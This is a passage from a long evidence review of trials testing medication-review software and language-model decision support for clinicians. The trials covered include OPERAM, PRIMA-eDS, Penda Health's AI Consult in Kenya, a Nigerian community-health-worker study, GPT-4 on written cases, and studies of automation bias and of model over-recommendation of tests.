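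Rieckert and colleagues think the evidence is strong enough to introduce the tool widely. This is reasonable if the aim is fewer tablets and lower costs, and if doctors can use the tool without much extra work, but it has not been shown to keep people out of hospital.

### Did the software simply fit badly into the working day?

STRIPA was separate from the software that Swiss GPs used for their records, and GPs had to spend time updating its data by hand. PRIMA-eDS also required manual entry. According to *Reduction of inappropriate medication in older populations by electronic decision support*, GPs or their assistants typed in each patient's drugs, diagnoses, symptoms, test results and frailty before the review could start. In SPPiRE, 45 patients in the intervention group never had their review, 36 of them for reasons related to the GP, usually a lack of time.

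Better integration would probably raise uptake, but OPERAM suggests that it would not be enough to reduce drug-related admissions much. In that trial, the research team did most of the work, and hospital doctors only had to discuss the results. Doctors and patients followed a share of the advice nearly three times as large as in SENATOR, but drug-related admissions hardly changed.

In MedSafer, a Canadian trial that McDonald and colleagues reported in 2022, software gave hospital teams a list of medicines to consider stopping. With the software, the share of patients who had a medicine stopped rose from about 30% to 55%. About 5% of patients had an adverse drug event in the month after leaving hospital, with or without the software. A month is too short to see every benefit of stopping a medicine, but the trial shows that prescribing can change considerably without an obvious effect on health.

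### Does one review wear off?

Older patients' medicines change often. In SPPiRE, where patients took about 17 medicines at the start, GPs with the review template stopped an average of 4.0 medicines per patient during the study and started 3.0. The other GPs stopped 2.9 and started 2.7. The review therefore led GPs to stop about one extra medicine per patient, among many other changes, and a hospital specialist could restart it at the next appointment.

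Blum and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in OPERAM. Some patients wanted to discuss a change with their GP first. By the time they did, a new illness might have taken priority, and the GP had only a written report to work from.

If this explanation is right, repeating the review may help. PRIMA-eDS repeated it at visits at 8, 16 and 24 months and has the most promising results in the table. The curves for admission or death began to separate after about a year. But the GPs with the software updated their patients' records more often (18.7 times per patient, compared with 12.1), so extra attention from the doctor could account for some of any benefit.

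### Were doctors right to refuse?

Low uptake would be a sign of good clinical judgement if much of the advice was poor. Doctors and researchers interviewed at the SENATOR hospitals gave this some support, describing many recommendations as of little relevance to acutely ill patients. For example, withdrawing a benzodiazepine during a serious infection can make things worse, even if the patient is prone to falls.

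Uptake in OPERAM also varied with the kind of advice. Doctors and patients followed 65% of recommendations to stop one of two similar drugs and 52% of those to stop a drug with no clear purpose, but 39% of those to stop a long-term benzodiazepine. Only 15% of recommendations to add a laxative for someone on opioids led to a change. People seem to have responded selectively, accepting simple changes and hesitating over those that were difficult for the patient or added another tablet.

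But these refusals probably left some patients worse off. Doctors followed fewer than a quarter of OPERAM's recommendations to start an ACE inhibitor for heart failure or coronary disease, or a statin for established vascular disease. Blum and colleagues note that these drugs are known to prevent hospital admissions. A patient who already takes ten medicines might reasonably decline an eleventh, though the trial cannot show how often the patient made that choice.

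How the advice is delivered also matters. Before SENATOR, O'Connor and colleagues ran a trial at a single Irish hospital in which a trained doctor applied the STOPP/START criteria by hand and explained the results to colleagues in person. They followed 81% of the advice to stop medicines and 87% of the advice to start them. Adverse drug reactions during the hospital stay fell from 21% to 12%. SENATOR's researchers hoped to get the same result from software alone, at a lower cost, but doctors followed 15% of its recommendations. The rules were largely the same in both trials, so their content cannot explain the whole difference. A colleague who explains the advice in person is harder to ignore than a printout, and can answer objections and drop recommendations that make no sense.

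### Could the trials have missed an improvement?

Some of the measures were crude. In OPERAM, 42% of patients in each group were still taking at least one unnecessary drug after two months. Blum and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their review reduced inappropriate prescribing, because 62% of patients with a recommendation had at least one carried out. That conclusion could be right, since a patient who stops one of three unnecessary drugs is better off but still counts as overusing medicines. However, the comparison group's doctors were also stopping drugs, so the 62% figure alone does not show what the review added.

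Random variation in ratings on the Medication Appropriateness Index could easily hide a real difference. Two assessors in OPTICA gave the same rating only 69% of the time, and a patient with seven medicines needed to lose just one point to count as improved.

The difficulty in PRIMUM was that patients started with few prescribing problems. An assessor gave points for problems with each patient's medicines, and about 350 of the 505 patients had a total of 5 or fewer. The average was under 5. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 2 points, which would have required removing about 40% of the points the assessor gave. After six months, the average total had fallen by 0.3 points with the software and 0.8 without it. Muth and colleagues conclude that there was "not enough scope for improvement".

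The index can detect improvements in prescribing. *How to Improve Healthcare for Patients with Multimorbidity and Polypharmacy* reports on MULTIPAP, a Spanish trial with 117 family doctors and 593 patients aged 65 to 74. Instead of software, the doctors received training in how to agree on realistic treatment goals with patients, and then interviewed each patient. The patients' index scores improved by 2.4 points more than the comparison group's after six months, and by 3.4 points more after a year. This was the clearest improvement in prescribing among the trials, although the patients were younger than in most of the others and better scores do not guarantee better health.

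### How much benefit was there to find?

Even a perfect medication review can prevent only the harm that comes from bad prescribing. In OPERAM's comparison group, 22.4% of patients had a drug-related hospital admission within a year, but only 9.6% had one the assessors considered preventable. Many of the other admissions resulted from side effects of drugs the patient had good reason to take.

A rough calculation shows how partial uptake of the advice limits the benefit a trial can find. If every preventable admission came from a problem the software had identified, and carrying out 42% of the advice prevented 42% of those admissions, the share of patients with a drug-related admission would fall from 22.4% to 18.4%, a relative reduction of 18%. This estimate is generous, since much of the advice concerned drugs such as antacids and vitamins, which seldom cause hospital admissions.

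The researchers designed OPERAM to detect a 30% reduction. Its hazard ratio of 0.95 (interval 0.77 to 1.17) makes a reduction that large unlikely but is compatible with one of 18%. A trial would need more than 4,000 patients, about twice as many as OPERAM had, to have a good chance of detecting the smaller effect. These trials therefore show that any benefit from reviewing medicines is smaller than the researchers hoped, but they don't prove that there is none.

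There are a few hints of such a benefit. After a year, patients in OPERAM's intervention group rated their own health 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did, and slightly fewer of them were admitted to hospital for any reason. The difference in self-rated health was statistically significant, but it was small and one of many that the researchers tested.

### Systematic reviews and the question of harm

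Combining the trials does not change the conclusion much. A 2018 Cochrane systematic review covered 32 studies of ways to improve older people's medicines. Rieckert and colleagues summarise it as finding an unclear effect on the appropriateness of prescribing and little or no difference in hospital admissions. A 2023 update, with 38 studies, did not make the benefits to patients any clearer. McCarthy and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 25 deprescribing trials that found a small reduction in the number of medicines.

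Several trial reports add that doctors reduced medicines without harming patients. PRIMA-eDS provides fairly good evidence for this, as it was large enough to make a substantial increase in admissions or deaths unlikely. SPPiRE looked for harm directly and found that 15 of the 826 medicines stopped in the intervention group led to a reported withdrawal reaction or a return of symptoms. Fourteen of these problems were mild and went away when the patient restarted the drug, but one patient went into hospital with severe depression eight weeks after stopping an antidepressant.

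OPTICA, with 323 patients, was too small to establish safety, and another trial suggests possible harm. In *Expert-based medication reviews to reduce polypharmacy in older patients in primary care*, three experts reviewed the medicines of people aged 75 or over in northern Italy and advised their GPs on what to stop. Within two years, 40.7% of these patients had an unplanned admission or died, compared with 32.0% of patients whose GPs received no advice. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.46, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.18. Chance could plausibly explain the difference, especially as the larger PRIMA-eDS trial's results leaned in the opposite direction. The result is still a reason to monitor patients after a medicine is stopped, which a one-off list of recommendations does not provide for.

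### Follow-up by people, and newer software

Some of the best results come from trials in which someone stayed in touch with the patient. Blum and colleagues describe a Danish trial of 1,499 hospital patients with polypharmacy. The most intensive version of the intervention included a motivational interview and follow-up calls to the professionals who looked after the patient at home. This version cut readmissions within 180 days by about a quarter. Drug-related readmissions fell by a fifth, though that drop could be due to chance.

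In one hospital, reviews by ward pharmacists reduced drug-related readmissions by 80% among people aged 80 or over. But Kempen and colleagues tested pharmacists' reviews in several Swedish hospitals, with and without calls after discharge, and found no reduction in unplanned hospital visits. Results from single hospitals with enthusiastic staff, including those of O'Connor and colleagues, have tended to shrink when other hospitals tried to repeat them.

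None of the seven trials in the table tested a language model. A newer system could fix some of the faults described here by looking for a flu vaccine in the doctor's notes, filling in the forms that GPs had to complete by hand, and leaving out advice that makes no sense for someone in intensive care. It might also introduce new errors, as happened in the NHS evaluation. Researchers would still have to follow patients after the review to show that the system improves health, because a higher score for its recommendations would not show whether anyone had stopped the right medicine or felt better for it.

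## Do language models improve doctors' treatment decisions?

Far fewer studies have tested language models that advise clinicians about real patients than have tested rule-based software. The most informative language-model studies so far took place in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria, where the people receiving the advice were not doctors and most of the patients were young. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about treating an 80-year-old on 12 medicines, but no closer evidence is available.

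### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and handles most of what a family doctor would. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and included in Penda's electronic record. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the model the notes so far and a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour. Green means it found no problem, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice.

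Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians who did not know which group a patient belonged to decided whether treatment had failed. Treatment had failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

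Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The failure rate was slightly higher with AI before adjustment, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a figure below 1 favours the tool.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the likely cause is that the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. This can happen because the researchers randomised officers, not clinics, and there were only about six officers per clinic. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw percentages mix that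 difference with the effect of the tool. The model behind the adjusted figure accounts for the clinic and the individual officer.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 failures in 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 failures in 3,000 (2.0%) |
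| Both clinics together | 105 failures in 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the totals make it look slightly harmful because three-quarters of the AI group went to the clinic where failure is more common.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, although it still doesn't establish a benefit, because the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so these results are not independent evidence.

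### Better plans, neglected warnings

The tool had a clearer effect on officers' notes. Physicians rated the notes from 2,000 consultations without knowing whether the officer had used the tool. The odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool (1.25 to 2.34), and ratings for the diagnosis and for the completeness of the note improved by similar amounts.

Specific treatment decisions did not clearly improve. Among patients with a fever, officers with the tool handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases, and officers without it did so in 46%. Of the patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment in the AI group and 24% in the comparison group. Chance could explain both differences, since these subgroups were small, but neither is what one would expect if treatment plans had become much better. Officers could copy the model's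 suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the wording of the notes.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red warnings. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

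Most of the unjustified responses must have involved disregarding at least some of the advice. Even if the physicians had judged the officer's response unjustified in all 195 cases where the officer followed the advice fully, 521 of the other 805 responses would still have been unjustified, so automation bias was evidently not the main problem here. Low uptake, which limited the polypharmacy trials, seems to affect language models too, even when the warning interrupts the clinician and the advice is usually good.

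The physicians may have judged somewhat harshly, because they worked from the record, which might not mention that a patient had refused a test or could not pay for it. Some red warnings were also about gaps in the notes, such as missing vital signs, and an officer who ignores one of those may still treat the patient correctly. And we cannot tell from a review of red warnings how often the model showed green when something was wrong.

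### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

Korom and colleagues had earlier studied the tool in 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, after Penda gave it to half its clinicians. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. For treatment, that meant one fewer visit with an error in every 14. Together, the two treatment figures imply that about 55% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, compared with about 48% of visits with it.

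In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI or Penda, which is a reason to give more weight to the later randomised trial. In both studies, reviewers preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but patients did not clearly do better.

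The high error rate helps explain this. If about half of all visits contain a treatment error and only one patient in 25 reports not feeling better, most errors cannot be keeping people ill for long. About 60% of the patients in the randomised trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A person given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, for example, has received the wrong treatment but will usually be well within two weeks.

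If 13% fewer treatment errors led to 13% fewer treatment failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%, or about 26 fewer failures per 10,000 patients. Even that is a generous assumption, because failures have other causes too. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions about how much patients of the same officer resemble one another, a trial would need roughly 130,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the smaller fall. They considered extending the trial to measure hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it after an analysis suggested that this would require more than 100,000 patients.

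The small number of events also limits what the trial can show about safety. Seventeen patients in the comparison group and 14 in the AI group died or were hospitalized, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. This rules out a large and obvious danger, but the trial could easily have missed a rare one.

Other treatment errors cause harm only after years. An untreated 50-year-old with high blood pressure probably won't feel worse after 14 days, and neither will someone whose statin was stopped by mistake. Two weeks of follow-up is reasonable for judging treatment of a chest infection, but nearly useless for judging whether an officer was right to start or stop a preventive medicine.

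The trial included very few patients like those who most need a medication review. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis (1.5%) were over 55. At a failure rate of 2%, about three of them would have had a treatment failure, far too few to compare the groups. The trial also excluded people who came for planned, non-urgent visits such as weight checks and vaccinations, so it focused on new and acute problems.

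The trial may also have underestimated what the tool could achieve elsewhere. Penda's systems were already unusually good. According to Korom and colleagues, an earlier rule-based program and other improvements had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Many officers in the comparison group had also probably used the first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned what triggered a red response. Officers who had already learned this would have kept that knowledge when they joined the comparison group.

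Encouragement from managers could also matter. In the earlier study, the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively promoting its use. The randomised trial offered officers no extra incentive to follow the advice, so it is the better guide to what happens when a clinic introduces the tool without extra encouragement.

### When the judge has examined the patient

In both Kenyan studies, the reviewers who rated treatment plans saw only what the clinician had written down. If the clinician forgot to ask about a symptom, the reviewer would not know about it either. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

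Their study involved 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often work where there is no doctor. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after a language model commented on it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and treated them, so no patient received a plan that the model had influenced. Afterwards, the physician rated the worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. A software fault initially caused the original plan to always appear first, so the researchers used these ratings for only 491 patients. They also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

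The model's comments had plenty of influence. Health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of their plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. Whether the plans got better depended on who was judging:

| Basis for judging the revised plans | Result |
|---|---|
| The health workers' own opinion | They overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful |
| Academic physicians who read the notes | The revised plans were better |
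| Physicians who had examined the patients | Little or no improvement |
| Laboratory tests | Fewer needless malaria tests, more needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and no clear rise in the number of cases found |

The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the workers' plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed around a third of all recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

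Missing information explains part of this. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved. But this closed only a small fraction of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians', so better notes alone would not have closed the gap.

Agreement with one physician is an imperfect standard, since another might have treated the patient differently. The laboratory results partly address this problem for three common conditions. A doctor might also have made better use of the advice than these health workers, who said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. But the academic reviewers' approval is hard to reconcile with the other results unless notes can improve without much improvement in care. That weakens the evidence from the odds ratio of 1.71 in Kenya but doesn't cancel it, because the two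 tools worked differently. AI Consult interrupted only for problems it rated as serious, whereas the Nigerian model commented on every plan.

### Doctors and GPT-4 on written cases

The main evidence about doctors themselves comes from an earlier randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025). Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 doctors had an hour to work through five written cases based on real patients. They received information about each case in stages and had to say what they would do next. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half could use only the usual sources.

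Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average against an expert marking scheme, compared with 35.7% for doctors without it. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

However, the scheme gave marks for good answers without deducting any for bad ones. A doctor could therefore gain marks by mentioning more options without judging any better, and a language model makes it easy to mention more. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for the length of the answers, the advantage shrank to 3.7 points but remained statistically significant, so length does not explain all of it. Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, but adjusting for time made less difference, leaving an advantage of 5.4 points.

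The share of answers that could have caused severe harm was almost identical, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. The trial therefore provides reasonable evidence that GPT-4 helped doctors think of things they would have left out, but little evidence that it stopped them from doing something dangerous.

Written cases also leave out much of what makes treatment decisions hard. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre lump found by chance on a lung scan. An immediate biopsy might be right for a patient who is unlikely to return, and repeat scans for one with a limited life expectancy. A written case can simply state these facts, which someone in a clinic would have to find out.

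The scores do not measure how the doctors and the model worked together. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied this separately in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, asking 12 clinicians to think aloud while they worked on complex written cases with a language model. The clinicians readily described the case in detail, but then tended to skim the answer for a single point that confirmed their view. They seldom asked the model to argue with them or compare options. They engaged more when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note, perhaps because writing one is familiar and makes doctors set out the problem properly.

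Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, but the pattern matches the reviews of OpenEvidence, which found that the platform often reinforced clinicians' decisions. A doctor who consults a model only to confirm a plan will save some time and may notice a missing detail, but will rarely discover that the plan was wrong.

### Do language models recommend too much care?

A model that helps doctors think of more options may also lead them to order more tests and referrals. In October 2026, *NEJM AI* published a study of this by Dvir Aran and colleagues, who gave 20 general-purpose language models 200 anonymised notes from American outpatient and emergency visits and asked for a care plan for each patient. They priced the tests and referrals in each plan at the rates paid by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people.

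The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit and the treating physicians' plans $97, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Subtracting the cost of tests from each total gives the approximate cost of referrals:

| Average cost per visit | Physicians | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 |
| Referrals | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |

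The average cost of recommended care ranged from $209 to $599 across models, so even the lowest average was more than twice the cost of the physicians' care. Systems built specifically for medicine did not recommend less expensive care, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). Telling the models to be careful with money narrowed the gap but did not close it.

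Much of the extra testing came from the two-thirds of visits at which the physician had ordered no tests. Depending on the model, AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of these visits, often a standard set of blood tests. The models also recommended nearly twice as many new medicines as the physicians did, according to Stanford Health Policy.

This is good evidence that language models, on their own, tend to recommend more tests and treatment. For an older patient, the main risk may be to health rather than money. A routine blood test can show a slightly abnormal result, which leads to another appointment and perhaps another tablet. An 85-year-old with slightly high blood sugar could end up on a drug that lowers it too far and causes a fall.

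The study does not show how much of the extra care was unnecessary. Aran and colleagues compared the models' plans with what physicians had done, and physicians miss things. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out. But the physicians had met the patients and may have seen that someone needed only reassurance, while the models had just the note. Nobody followed the patients to see whether the extra tests would have found disease early or merely caused worry.

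The study also does not show how spending would change if doctors used these models, because doctors would reject some of the advice. The Nigerian health workers accepted a third of their model's recommendations. If doctors accepted the same share of the extra care, the cost would rise by about $70 per visit instead of $217.

How a tool is set up probably also matters. In Kenya, the model criticised a plan that the officer had already made, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues wrote their instructions to discourage excessive testing, but the model's feedback still led health workers to add tests that came back negative.

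Counting the cost of tests and referrals also leaves out any benefit from a model suggesting that a patient stop a medicine. That may be the most useful advice it could give for someone who already takes 12.

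## Do clinicians notice when a recommendation is wrong?

Clinician review works only as well as the clinician can tell good advice from bad. If a language model suggests an unnecessary blood test and the doctor crosses it out, the patient is unaffected. Doctors who accept every recommendation pass on all of the model's mistakes, and they gain nothing from consulting it if they reject every one.

### Two ways for a review to fail

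Automation bias leads doctors to accept wrong advice. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to act on automated advice even when it is right. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) suggests that doctors are particularly prone to algorithm aversion after seeing a system make mistakes or raise too many alerts.

The same group of clinicians can show signs of relying on AI both too much and too little. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits to Penda Health's Kenyan clinics in 2024 in which the clinician asked GPT-4o for advice. A panel of physicians judged that 115 of the answers contained harmful advice, and in 67 of these cases (58%) some or all of it appeared in the clinician's final notes. The clinician's first notes contained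 a safety problem in 547 visits, and the model's advice led the clinician to remove or reduce it in only 118 of them (22%).

At least part of clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice over good in these figures arises because they often changed nothing in response to the model, as happened in 62% of visits. The researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing an unsuitable treatment that the clinician had already written down. Bad advice of this kind reaches the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas good advice takes effect only if the clinician changes something. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

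Agweyu and colleagues reported that in the later trial at the same clinics, physicians judged most of the officers' responses to red warnings unjustified. However, clinicians sometimes refuse advice for reasons other than aversion. Some of the Swiss GPs in OPTICA turned down recommendations because the patient was doing well on the current medicines.

### Sixty patients with the wrong labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments to test whether doctors notice that an AI system is wrong once they see how their patients fare. Doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug that had not yet been proved effective. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and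 immediately learned whether that patient recovered. Afterward, the doctor rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

Patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the experiment with a working drug (105 doctors), 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was the difference, 50. In the experiment with a useless drug (118 doctors), 70% recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

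| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients who received it | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients who received it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: doctors' average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average doctor withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive. Six or seven more of those patients would have recovered if they had received it.

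By following the AI system's labels, doctors also produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. They gave the working drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A doctor who noticed only which group did better would conclude that the system was right. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

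Doctors gave the useless drug an average rating of 47 for "less sensitive" patients, even though they left enough of these patients untreated to see, by keeping count, that patients did just as well without it. The average doctor left about 19 patients in this group untreated, and about 13 of them recovered.

The experiments were very artificial. Vinas and colleagues told the doctors nothing about the patients except their labels, and did not say whether anyone had tested the AI system, so many doctors may have assumed it was reliable. It is also unclear whether the doctors made mistakes because the labels came from AI. No group of doctors received the same labels from a human colleague, and in an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers had not attributed to AI. Doctors' attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how often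 they gave the drug.

In ordinary practice, doctors know much more about each patient but get much poorer feedback. A GP who prescribes statins on an AI system's advice will not see 60 outcomes in one sitting.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Training in the weaknesses of AI might make doctors more alert. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers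 Clinicians Wrong*.

Assessors who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given sound advice and 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (8.3 to 19.7). The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so reasoning scores in those cases probably fell by about twice the average difference, or close to 28 points.

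Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has a similar effect. A mislabelled blood sample or a colleague's mistaken note would presumably lower doctors' scores too. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a human source. It also had no group without advice, so some of the 14-point difference may come from sound advice raising scores rather than flawed advice lowering them.

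Their reply is a good argument against concluding that doctors are especially prone to trusting machines. It is less reassuring about safety, because a misdiagnosed patient is no better off if a colleague could have caused the same mistake. If doctors handle wrong AI advice much as they handle any other wrong information, more teaching about AI may achieve little, and reducing the number of errors or marking doubtful answers looks more promising.

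Doctors would also make some of the same mistakes without any advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw a wrong suggestion from the AI system gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the system's suggestion was wrong but hidden from physicians, they still gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40.4%). The difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the 40.4% rate implies that about 21 of the 29 matching errors would have happened anyway. Doctors often make the same errors as the system, which makes them a weaker check on it.

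Both of these studies concerned diagnosis, and their results may not fully apply to treatment. A wrong diagnosis usually conflicts with something in the case, such as a symptom it fails to explain, but wrong treatment advice for an older patient may not conflict with anything in the record. In the NHS evaluation, for example, the advice to restart a frail 80-year-old's heart medicines matched the usual guidance for her diseases.

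### Wrong advice about a dose

Intensive care doctors were much better at noticing dangerous doses. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and those for two of the patients were unsafe. The doctors also said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the recommended dose automatically.

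Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion, but they would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, doctors changed their minds only 5% of the time.

For a rough estimate of what this would mean if unsafe advice were less common, suppose 80 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are harmful, which is close to the rate in the Kenyan clinics.

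| How the doctor reviews | Harmful recommendations that get through | Good recommendations stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 920 |
| Stops 83% of harmful and 29% of good ones | 14 | 267 |

A doctor who performed like those in the simulation would remove most of the danger, but would reject about four good recommendations for every harmful one. How much harm this does depends on what the doctor does instead. Nobody knows the best doses of these drugs for an individual patient with sepsis, so a doctor who overrules a safe recommendation may well choose something just as good.

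The 83% is probably too optimistic for everyday errors, because Festor and colleagues defined unsafe doses as extreme ones. They also told the doctors that the system had not yet been tried prospectively, which gave the doctors a reason to be careful. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, showed that they looked more often at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look more at the system's explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised strange doses from experience. Doctors can catch a tenfold overdose this way, but not an ordinary dose of a drug that the patient should no longer take.

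Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested less obvious errors. Their AI system had improved on doctors' original decisions across the records of 6,928 patients, but it did much worse in complex cases. They gave 228 American critical care physicians its advice on six complex decisions. A physician who always followed the advice would have chosen the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3%, and those who received less prescriptive advice in 42.9%.

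Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their assessments. The physicians did not accept the advice blindly. However, the 31.8% is the result that blind acceptance would have achieved, not how well physicians do alone, so the comparison does not show that the advice improved their decisions.

The doctors in both sepsis studies were working in their own specialty and had far more information than the single label that Vinas and colleagues supplied. But many questions doctors ask OpenEvidence are outside their specialty.

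### Telling doctors when to be suspicious

Software could mark the answers that most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomising 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups evaluated six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an estimate of the advice's accuracy with a traffic-light colour. The estimate was based on ratings from three language models from different families.

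Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the drop in scores that flawed advice caused in their earlier trial, although the two trials involved different models and physicians. The researchers tested the general figure and the case-by-case rating together, so it is unclear which helped.

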